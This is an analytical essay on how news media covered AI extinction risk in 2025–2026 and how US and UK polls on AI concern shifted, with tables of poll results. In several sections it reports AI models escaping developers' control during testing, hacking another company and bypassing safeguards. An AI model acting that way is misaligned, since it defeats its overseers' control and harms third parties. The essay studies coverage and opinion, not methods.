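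TechRadar's first article did not mention the summer's incidents. It attributed the calls for a kill switch to AI companies' "fear-based marketing". The incidents may still have affected coverage indirectly, by giving Sobel a reason to approach the Lords and giving the BBC a politician to report on. That would fit Bennett's theory that reporters follow officials at least as well as it fits the theory that they follow events. The comparison is therefore consistent with the incidents having affected coverage, but it cannot show by how much. A better test would count articles about many AI proposals before and after July, including proposals that no politician revived.

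### An American committee on artificial general intelligence

In December 2025 Congress had passed a clause about highly advanced AI with even less publicity. It was section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, from which lawmakers had just kept out the ban on state AI laws. The section ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee has to study how advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks), might develop, assess what rival countries are doing and propose how the military should adopt and oversee such systems.

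DefenseScoop, a trade site about military technology, reported the plan before the final vote, and law firms included it in summaries for defence contractors. Unlike the moratorium, the clause caused no public dispute within the governing party. Few people object to a committee, and a reporter covering a defence act with thousands of provisions would be unlikely to lead with this one.

### Whether to do it quietly

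The steering committee shows how advocates can benefit from a clause that gets little publicity. The clause became law without a separate campaign, and it requires senior officials to think about a subject that many politicians still regarded as science fiction. Publicity might have attracted opponents, or made one party treat the committee as the other's project. Even a failed amendment can be useful. Sobel's gave ControlAI a list of sympathetic MPs and a text that others could adapt.

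Voters have not asked for such a clause and may not know it exists, so politicians risk little by ignoring or repealing it. The steering committee is also due to end on 31 December 2027. In Britain, new clause 12 would have left the decisive step to regulations that a later minister could choose not to make.

The other objection is a lack of scrutiny, which safety advocates can hardly dismiss after complaining about the moratorium. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, raised it against the British government's October amendment. According to Smith, the amendment would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refused, but it arrived at the last substantive stage, leaving probably one day to examine it. Smith also warned that regulation could delay Britain's access to foreign models, citing research that found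 7 percent of releases arrived later than in the United States, or not at all. A longer debate would have given companies and the public time to find mistakes, though it might not have changed the result.

Staying quiet is easiest to justify for committees, reports and other measures that impose little on anyone, and much harder for a power to switch off a data centre. Companies would discover that power as soon as they had to install the equipment, and ministers would have to defend its use to people whose services had just stopped working. Sobel and ControlAI spoke to *The Telegraph* about their version and posted about it online, but it remained fairly obscure until September.

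## July to December 2026: extinction risk leads the news

On 14 September 2026, three days after the British government rejected the kill switch, American television networks led their evening news with the fear that AI could kill everyone. The story had begun with an incident about eight weeks earlier.

### From July's disclosures to the evening news

In the week of 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped human control and hacked another company. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) compared the episode to science fiction. Nate Soares, whose argument had not led to an article in May, told AP it was a "warning shot". Yoshua Bengio called it a wake-up call, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, demanded compulsory independent safety tests. The article also quoted a sceptic, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun,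 who said OpenAI needed to raise money and had always told stories about how dangerous its models were, which investors took to mean the models were powerful.

Anthropic soon made a similar disclosure about one of its own systems, and Meta made another, according to *Has AI Gone Rogue?* by Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology. Newport complained that such stories dominated technology news that summer and said the AI companies' uncertain finances deserved more attention.

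On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, with Casar as co-sponsor. The bill would also direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, but reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, since the sponsors had not yet released the full text. The same day OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

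Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later, on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In seven posts on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate because researchers who could see the dangers carried on, believing that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not call the work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

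The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Their chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, named Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the other executives who called for one that week. But the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, described what Amodei had published as a plan to keep building. Both descriptions may be fair, since a company can call for an industry-wide slowdown and keep building in the meantime.

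Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, called the story the "consensus top story" on the three old American networks' evening news on Monday 14 September. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that looks for liberal bias, and may have exaggerated the tone of the broadcasts, but the running order is harder to exaggerate because any viewer could check it. By McCombs and Shaw's rule from 1968, a story in that position was major. That evening's edition of The Week, an American news digest, also opened with the question of whether AI would end humanity (*AI could kill us all*, 2026).

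### What reporters had that they had lacked in May

The warning was not new. In *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Pearl (2026) was astonished by the reaction to this "not-at-all breaking news", and Coxon agreed that he had revealed no secrets about what AI leaders believed. Something other than the content of the warning must therefore explain the coverage.

Coxon told *Wired* that his posts had stood out from many similar ones because AI systems had recently escaped their test environments. This fits the theory that journalists wait for something to happen. In May an editor could have objected that nobody had ever seen an AI system escape its developer's control, but by September that was no longer true. However, the OpenAI disclosure was seven weeks old when Coxon resigned, so the incidents probably made his warning believable without making it urgent.

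Coxon was also an insider, and reporters had long quoted people from AI companies more than anyone else. Soares had been making much the same argument from outside for years. But insiders had resigned before. By 13 September Coxon's posts had 169 million views, which paddo put at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Leike was far more senior and had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence. View counts from different years are not strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Leike had complained mainly that safety was losing out to new products, while Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

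After Coxon posted, a serving manager agreed with his accusation and the chief executive mostly agreed too. This was unusual, because when an employee resigns in protest, the company normally denies the accusation and reporters print the denial. Editors therefore had less reason to treat Coxon as one disgruntled young man.

He was also much easier to write about than an open letter, because he was one person who had just given up his job. He told Axios that he would not profit from any rise in Anthropic's value, because he had left before he was entitled to his shares. He gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, then talked to *Wired*, *TIME* and others. Somebody created a Wikipedia article about him the day after he resigned. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), a profile from 17 September, presented him as the face of AI safety. None of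 the 134,000 signatories of the statement on superintelligence had become its face, and the best known were already famous for something else.

Politicians then began to disagree in public. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reported alarm in both parties by the afternoon of 9 September. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, accused the companies of running blindly to be first with a "death machine". Ted Cruz, who a year earlier had led the Senate campaign to stop states from regulating AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. President Trump, however, called the fears a "hoax", as Graham (2026) recounted in *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* on the Fox News website.

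Bennett's theory predicts heavy coverage at this point, because officials with power over the outcome openly disagreed, including some within the governing party. A similar split had made the moratorium news in June 2025. In September, though, most of the politicians Axios quoted spoke up after Coxon's posts had spread, which suggests that politicians did not start the story, though they probably helped keep it going.

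These changes all came within a few weeks, so nobody can say which mattered most. A resignation without the incidents might have drawn no more coverage than Leike's, and the incidents on their own had led mainly to stories about one company's security. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, had a simpler explanation, that claims like Coxon's get huge coverage because they "always do". The experience of Soares, whose book had a title at least as frightening, counts against this.

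### Did reporters pass on false claims?

Some critics of the September coverage thought reporters had spread false or unchecked claims. Bode had complained in July about lazy stories on AI escaping control, and was angrier by September. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) called extinction "a completely unsubstantiated claim" from people without the experience or credentials to make it, and accused an ad-dependent press of hysteria. In France, *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"; Prévost, 2026) described the week as a journalistic failure and a media panic that delighted the industry.

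Bode's main factual point is that no evidence shows software is close to "full human awareness". That may well be right, but Coxon and Hubinger do not seem to have claimed otherwise. Coxon's posts were about companies losing control of systems that improve themselves, and Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. Neither statement depends on AI being conscious, and the July hack did not depend on it either. Bode himself thought automated hacking had reached a frightening new scale and speed.

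The charge of credulity is stronger against interviews than against reporting as a whole. The AP article in July quoted a sceptic who explained how OpenAI might benefit from the disclosure. But in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Ball (2026) described a CNN interview in which Coxon was asked how AI might cause extinction and pointed to the recent hack. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether that was all he had. Viewers needed to hear what would have to happen between a hack and human extinction.

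*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball's October essay for *Prospect*, cited a 9 September interview on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball believed that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he objected to the assumption that people who make a technology must know best what it will do to the world. The linguist Emily Bender similarly criticised how news coverage that month presented people as experts.

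This is the best of the criticisms, although Ball goes too far in arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable. Employees are better placed than outsiders to know what unreleased models can do. Hubinger was an excellent source for the statement that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, because that was closer to a fact about his own department than to a prediction. The 10 percent figure was a guess about humanity's future, and running a research team gives nobody special knowledge of that.

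Ball also complained that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at the number. Some reporters were careful with such numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* said there was no scientific way to determine the odds, and quoted Hinton saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The table compares Hubinger's estimate with those Axios listed.

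| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe, no date given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Existential catastrophe, no date given |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome", no date given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Existential catastrophe, no date given |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Death of all humans within a decade |
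| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Existential catastrophe, no date given |

The numbers are hard to compare because, as Axios warned, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Hubinger may be more worried than Musk, even though his figure is 10 percent and Musk's is 20, because Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years. A headline that gives a figure without its definition can therefore mislead readers even when it quotes the figure correctly.

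Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, also disputed Coxon's background, arguing that most reports had wrongly presented him as a programmer who grew alarmed at what he was building. According to Goertzel, Coxon had feared AI before he joined either company, belonged to an organised movement, and chose his moment to speak with its support. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, so he is not neutral, but he thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt.

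If Goertzel is right about the chronology, Coxon was already frightened when he arrived, so his resignation is weaker evidence that working inside the companies frightens people. That would not make his description of the companies less accurate, and Hubinger's agreement is better evidence on that question. Weiss-Blatt's old demand that reporters ask which ideas shaped a person's warning was reasonable here. Critics also left things out. Bode introduced Coxon as someone who had worked at Anthropic "for all of four months", which was true, but did not mention his longer stint at OpenAI.

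### Had the models "gone rogue"?

Many news reports described the July hack as a case of AI "going rogue". Ball likened the phrase to a description of a "silicon serial killer", and quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed OpenAI for not having proper security measures. Newport called the companies' experiments "spectacularly negligent". He said, by analogy, that someone who straps a garden strimmer to a dog should not complain that the dog went rogue when it damages the neighbours' cars.

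In Entman's terms, the critics objected to the cause the stories named. The remedy might be an international treaty or a ban if the cause is a machine with a will of its own, but a fine, a lawsuit or better supervision if it is a careless company. Nerlich, the Nottingham blogger who had counted British articles on existential risk, noticed the same thing in a report OpenAI had commissioned on the hack. She told Ball that the report described the AI agents as if they were staff on a research project but gave the company itself no such role or norms of conduct.

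The two accounts are more compatible than the argument suggests. Newport blames the companies for letting an unpredictable system act unsupervised for long periods. People who worry about extinction expect developers to do the same with more capable systems because they are in a hurry. People can want limits on such a system, and worry about what a much more capable one would do, without believing it is malicious. Still, the critics had a point about the wording, because a reader who saw only the word "rogue" would have learned little about who was responsible.

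### Too much attention, or attention to the wrong thing?

Other critics objected mainly to how much space the warnings took up. Lennard argued in *The Intercept* that talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient way" to avoid the known harms of AI, whatever the executives really believed. Lennard also found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms just as the chief executives started talking about the apocalypse. Bode thought the press had ignored corruption and deregulation, and that the truly deadly problem was regulators who no longer functioned.

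The timing of the executives' statements looks less suspicious given that they spoke in the days after Coxon, a junior employee, had embarrassed their industry. That gave them a more immediate reason to respond than the protests over data centres did. They do not appear to have created the opportunity, though they may have used it.

Attention to extinction risk did not necessarily come at the expense of present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction had not made readers care less about immediate harms, though an experiment with five headlines cannot reproduce a week in which every network led with the same story. Among politicians, Sanders addressed both concerns, calling for a moratorium on data centres as well as a ban on superintelligence. In *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, the left-wing magazine Current Affairs also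 argued that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asked why private companies should have so much power over the future.

Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, made the older complaint that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment. Lennard acknowledged that AI companies' share prices fell during the week of the warnings. The fall is some evidence against the theory that investors take warnings of danger as a sign that AI will be powerful, but share prices move for many reasons, and a few days' trading shows little about what investors will pay over several years.

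Critics on the right also wanted less coverage, but for almost the opposite reason. Lennard feared that the warnings would keep lawmakers from regulating what AI companies were already doing, whereas Bonilla feared that they would produce regulation and suspected the networks of campaigning for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would end up protecting the big AI companies from competitors. Graham's column compared the warnings to past panic about global warming. Lennard's and Bonilla's fears could both come true if Congress passed a law on superintelligence and ignored everything else, so the text of whatever law Congress eventually passes will be better evidence of who was right than the September headlines.

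The newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), in *Fox News*, reviewed 20 hours of the channel from the week ending 20 September and concluded that Fox had defended the AI industry. The reviewer found this odd because polls showed that most Americans were worried about AI. The newsletter is openly hostile to Fox, and 20 hours is only about an eighth of a week's broadcasting, but the review suggests that Fox and ABC viewers may have received quite different accounts of the same warning.

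Hugh Linehan, a columnist for *The Irish Times*, wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers", a complaint that people on any side could share. Reporters could not say how likely extinction was, because experts' estimates differed by a factor of thousands and no experiment could test them. But reporters could explain what the experts disagreed about, as the Axios explainer partly did. It described how people might use AI to make weapons or might lose control of it, cited an international scientific report's finding that current systems were not capable of causing such a loss of control, and listed the abilities they would need, such as planning over long periods and resisting attempts to switch them off. Readers could use that list, unlike a percentage, to judge the next incident for themselves.

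### Whether the attention lasted

No article counts or Google search figures from that autumn have come to light, so it is uncertain how quickly interest faded. Views on X are the only measure of attention with figures for more than one date. Axios reported 142 million about a day and a half after Coxon posted, and paddo reported 169 million on 13 September. If both counted the same posts, roughly 84 percent of the views in the first five days came in the first day and a half. That would be a fast decline, but only in views of the posts. The three television networks were slower and led with the subject on the sixth day.

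Later coverage often followed government action or new incidents. According to Houck's NewsBusters article *We Are DOOMED* (30 September 2026), ABC and CBS criticised the result when a White House summit on AI ended without new regulation. IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (8 October 2026) covered Coxon again, along with proposed rules for New York City and OpenAI tests in which models had bypassed safeguards. British ministers announced their alternatives to the kill switch the same month. These articles show that coverage continued, but they don't show how much there was, because anyone who looks for articles on AI and extinction can find a few from almost any month since 2014.

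By December at least one columnist had lost patience with the warnings. In *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, published in *The Irish Times* on 6 December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) wrote that the people giving them never seemed able to name specific projects or companies that could be shut down, or individuals who could be punished. That is unfair to Coxon, who had named two companies, and to Sanders, who had proposed a ban. It is fairer to executives who ask for a general slowdown while their own laboratories keep working. The newspaper illustrated the column with that week's "doomsday klaxon", a warning from technology companies about the need for new encryption that quantum computers cannot break. That warning had nothing to do with extinction, but the newspaper evidently grouped it with those that did.

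## How awareness and concern changed from 2015 to 2026

In September 2026, while AI extinction risk was leading the news, American pollsters rushed to ask people about it, but few seem to have had earlier results for comparison. The Existential Risk Observatory and YouGov did have earlier results. The Observatory has measured unprompted awareness since December 2022, and by August 2026 it had risen almost fivefold. YouGov has measured prompted concern since April 2023. Concern fell, then recovered, and in April 2026 was almost exactly at its April 2023 level.

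### More people think of AI unprompted

When the Existential Risk Observatory first asked Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction, 7 percent named AI. The share was 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in August 2026.

Only about 300 people answered each time, so each change between surveys is uncertain. The margin of error for the difference between two random samples is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). For the last change, from 24 to 34 percent, it is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 7 points. The true rise in those eight months was probably between 3 and 17 points, which could mean that awareness hardly moved or that it grew by more than two-thirds.

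The 3-point increase between April 2023 and April 2024 has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so there may have been no real increase that year. The total increase of 27 points since December 2022 has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is far too large to be due to chance.

The Observatory also thinks awareness has been rising faster lately, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's release, though it calls this speculative. Its figures show a rise of about 1.25 points a month in both periods and less than half a point a month in between. But the margins of error are so wide that the recent acceleration could easily be due to chance.

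The formula also assumes random sampling, which Prolific does not provide. Chatbots may also have written some of the answers. If they wrote 6 percent of them, the higher of the two estimates Langer cited, and always named AI, a true figure of 30 percent among human respondents would have appeared as 34 percent. Chatbots could therefore account for up to 4 points of the latest rise, or less if they also answered some of the December survey.

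The Observatory's figure of 24 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole. In August 2025, four months before the Observatory's survey, YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 adult citizens a list and asked them to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction. Only 16 percent picked "robots / artificial intelligence", behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and a meteor (22). YouGov's figure was lower even though people should be more likely to pick AI from a list than to name it in answer to an open question, as the Observatory's respondents did. People who answer surveys on Prolific may think about AI more than others do. YouGov's list may also have drawn answers away from AI, because it included ten other causes, some of which would not have occurred to many people, such as the bees dying out (11 percent).

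According to the Observatory, some participants also contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously. But even if the measured level were off by a fairly large amount, the trend would still be upward.

### Concern fell, then came back

YouGov's series begins with a very large poll in April 2023, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*. The table shows how many respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, along with an event from the weeks or months before each poll.

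| Survey dates | Americans surveyed | Concerned | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | Open letter calling for a pause |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | The same letter |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | Veto of SB 1047 |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | Paris summit |
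| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | Senate dispute over the moratorium |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | Release of *The AI Doc* |

The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a report on YouGov's data.

The population surveyed changed from all adults to adult citizens. This probably made little difference, because YouGov polled both groups in the same month and found 46 percent concerned each time. Critics had complained that the first of those polls mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. In the second, YouGov therefore moved the "profound risks" question to the end, asked about eight other threats as well, and let respondents answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which one in ten did. The share who were concerned stayed the same, so the earlier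 questions did not cause the original result.

A more serious limitation is that the series starts 12 days after the pause letter, so it has no reading from before that spring's burst of coverage. Monmouth University polls found that 44 percent of Americans were worried in 2015 that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 55 percent in January 2023. The wording differs from YouGov's, so the 55 percent can't be compared with YouGov's 46 percent. But Monmouth's two figures suggest that many people would say they were worried long before most of them had read much about the subject, and that the number grew before either of the 2023 open letters.

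Pew Research Center asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, then was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. Like prompted concern about extinction, this broader concern has not grown since 2023, but it did not dip in 2024.

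Overall concern returned to roughly 46 percent, but concern within age groups changed a lot. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Three years later, YouGov (2026) found 43 percent in the younger group and 44 percent in the older one. Groups of two or three hundred people have margins of error of at least 6 or 7 points, but shifts of 17 and 14 points in opposite directions are hard to attribute to chance. Nobody appears to have explained these shifts, but perhaps young people became used to chatbots while older people were only starting to hear about them.

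### "Could", "will" and "likely"

Individual polls gave figures from 4 to 73 percent, mostly because they asked about different things. Five weeks before the midterm elections, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll by the London firm Public First for *Politico* that asked people to rate the size of the risk. The Argument, an American online magazine, asked voters in summer 2026 whether extinction was likely. In the same month as YouGov's first polls, Rethink Priorities (2023) had also asked how likely extinction was, but within set time periods.

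| Question | Pollster and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, US adults, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Public First for *Politico*, 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, 1,099 US adult citizens, spring 2026 | 45% concerned |
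| Likelihood of AI ending the human race | YouGov, 1,000 US adult citizens, April 2023 | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Any three possible causes of extinction within 100 years | Existential Risk Observatory, about 300 US adults, August 2026 | 34% named AI |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | About a quarter said likely |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
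| Up to three most likely causes, from a list | YouGov, 1,128 US adult citizens, August 2025 | 16% chose AI |
| Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, same sample | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Single most likely cause, from a list | Rethink Priorities, same sample | 4% chose AI |

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is 28 points above YouGov's figure from the spring. Some of the difference comes from unsure respondents, who made up 18 percent of YouGov's sample, while at most 2 or 3 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 54 percent were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74 percent in Quinnipiac's. The remaining 20 points could reflect the summer's news, since the polls were about six months apart, or equally the difference in wording. Someone can worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival without worrying much that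 it "will cause the end of the human race".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) used an even weaker claim. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could mean injuring only one person.

The figures are much lower when a question sets a time limit. In Rethink Priorities' poll, more than half of those who thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years did not think it that likely within ten. The *Politico* question had no time limit, which may be one reason its figure was so high.

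Headlines sometimes overstated poll results. Landymore (2026) reported the *Politico* poll for the technology site Futurism under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The poll asked how large the risk was, though, not how afraid people were. The 63 percent included 26 percent who called the risk only moderate, 20 percent who called it significant and 17 percent who were "almost certain". The last group may well be terrified, but it is not a majority. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

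In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 46 percent of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending humanity, which placed AI fifth of nine threats. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons and as many about a world war, followed by 53 percent for a pandemic and 52 percent for climate change. But 25 percent said they were concerned about an alien invasion, so some of those who said the same about AI were probably not expressing a settled fear.

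In the same poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43 percent were concerned. Higher percentages were concerned about five specific ways it might happen, although the general question includes all of them. People seem to find a disaster more worrying once somebody names a cause. Similarly, only 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" might end the human race, although that covers AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

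Swapping "will" for "could", or adding a date, seems to change poll results a great deal, but other changes of wording hardly mattered. YouGov randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the letter, and 60 percent when it also mentioned their critics.

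It is also unclear what people imagine when they agree that AI threatens humanity. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. Many people who worry about human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments, whereas most of the advocates' warnings are about AI that nobody controls.

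Far fewer polls have been repeated outside the United States. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether they thought it realistic that AI might wipe out humanity. "Realistic" is also ambiguous, since a person can think a 2 percent chance of dying in an operation is realistic and still expect to survive. The same month, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found worry rising in Britain too, though "impact" covers jobs and much else besides extinction.

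### Liberals and conservatives move apart

For years, concern about AI had little to do with party. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45 percent of conservatives and 42 percent of liberals were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was 44 percent among conservatives.

The next table compares Democrats' and Republicans' answers to several questions. The 2023 row is from a YouGov poll of registered voters that the radio station WIOD reported, and the June 2025 row is from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Two rows cover the pace of development. The first is from a YouGov poll (2026), and the second is from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported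 in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The last row is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
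| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half |
| 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% |

Until the summer of 2026, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried, with Republicans sometimes slightly more so. Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology and decision-making, found in October 2025 that people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI. The wide gaps between the parties all date from September 2026.

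The questions in the table differ too much to form a single trend, but the two about the pace of AI development are fairly similar. From the earlier question to the later one, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called development too fast grew from 5 points to about 25. Most of that growth came from Republicans, who became less likely to say so, while Democrats became only slightly more likely to. Different pollsters asked the two questions, so some of the change may be due to their methods.

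An obvious explanation is that people take their position on an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. President Trump called the fears a hoax in September and has resisted slowing AI down. Republicans who had no firm view could have followed him, and Democrats could have reacted against him. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 4 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Another 42 percent of Republicans were not sure, which suggests that many could still go either way, especially since Ted Cruz and some other Republicans were calling the risks frightening.

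The figures for liberals and conservatives are harder to explain this way. Conservatives were no less concerned than in 2023, so Trump at most prevented a rise. Liberals' concern could have increased at any time in those three years. The news in September may have contributed, or a wider distrust of technology executives who had grown close to the president. Comparing the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in September with the 4-point gap between parties in April also exaggerates the speed of the change, because self-described liberals and conservatives tend to be further apart than Democrats and Republicans. The gap between Harris and Trump voters in the *Politico* poll was 10 points.

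Republicans and Democrats still agree on a good deal. In that poll, 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In *Trump and AI*, 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, as did 80 percent of Democrats. Ortutay and Sanders reported that most people in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Advocates had long feared that if their cause became associated with one party, the other would reject it. By the end of September, Republicans were less worried than Democrats but had not rejected the cause.

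### Whether the coverage did it

The Observatory guesses that awareness rose in 2026 because of faster AI progress, what it calls the "rogue AI summer", and the media attention. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked another company, so coverage of that episode could have contributed to the rise measured in the Observatory's August survey. Coxon's resignation came too late to affect it. But the previous survey was in December 2025, and *The AI Doc* and many sponsored videos also reached the public in those eight months. The data can't separate their effects from the effect of the news.

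Press coverage matches the fall in concern in YouGov's polls better than it matches the recovery. Concern fell from 43 percent in November 2023 to 36 percent a year later, a drop too large to be chance, and observers on both sides of the argument thought the press was losing interest in extinction at about that time. Concern rose again between March and June 2025, when AI news was mostly about jobs and business, and had reached 45 percent by early April 2026, more than three months before the July hack.

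Growing dislike of AI in general would explain the recovery better. According to YouGov (2025), the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, while the share concerned about extinction rose from 36 to 43 percent. In a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Someone who has come to dislike AI because of deepfakes or a redundancy may well answer "somewhat concerned" when a pollster asks about human extinction. If so, news coverage still matters, but stories about jobs could raise concern about extinction without mentioning it.

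These broader measures also hardly moved when extinction led the news. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure was 53 percent at the end of September, slightly lower than in March. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was 63 percent in February, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64 percent in the Associated Press poll seven months later. These two figures are only roughly comparable because Pew allowed people to say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did. The month of alarming headlines may have made Democrats more worried and Republicans less, leaving the totals about the same.

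That would also be an effect of coverage, though not the one advocates hoped for. Fox and ABC viewers, for example, seem to have received quite different accounts of the warnings. But they may have chosen their channel because of opinions they already held, so a poll that simply compared the two groups could not show whether the opinions or the coverage came first.

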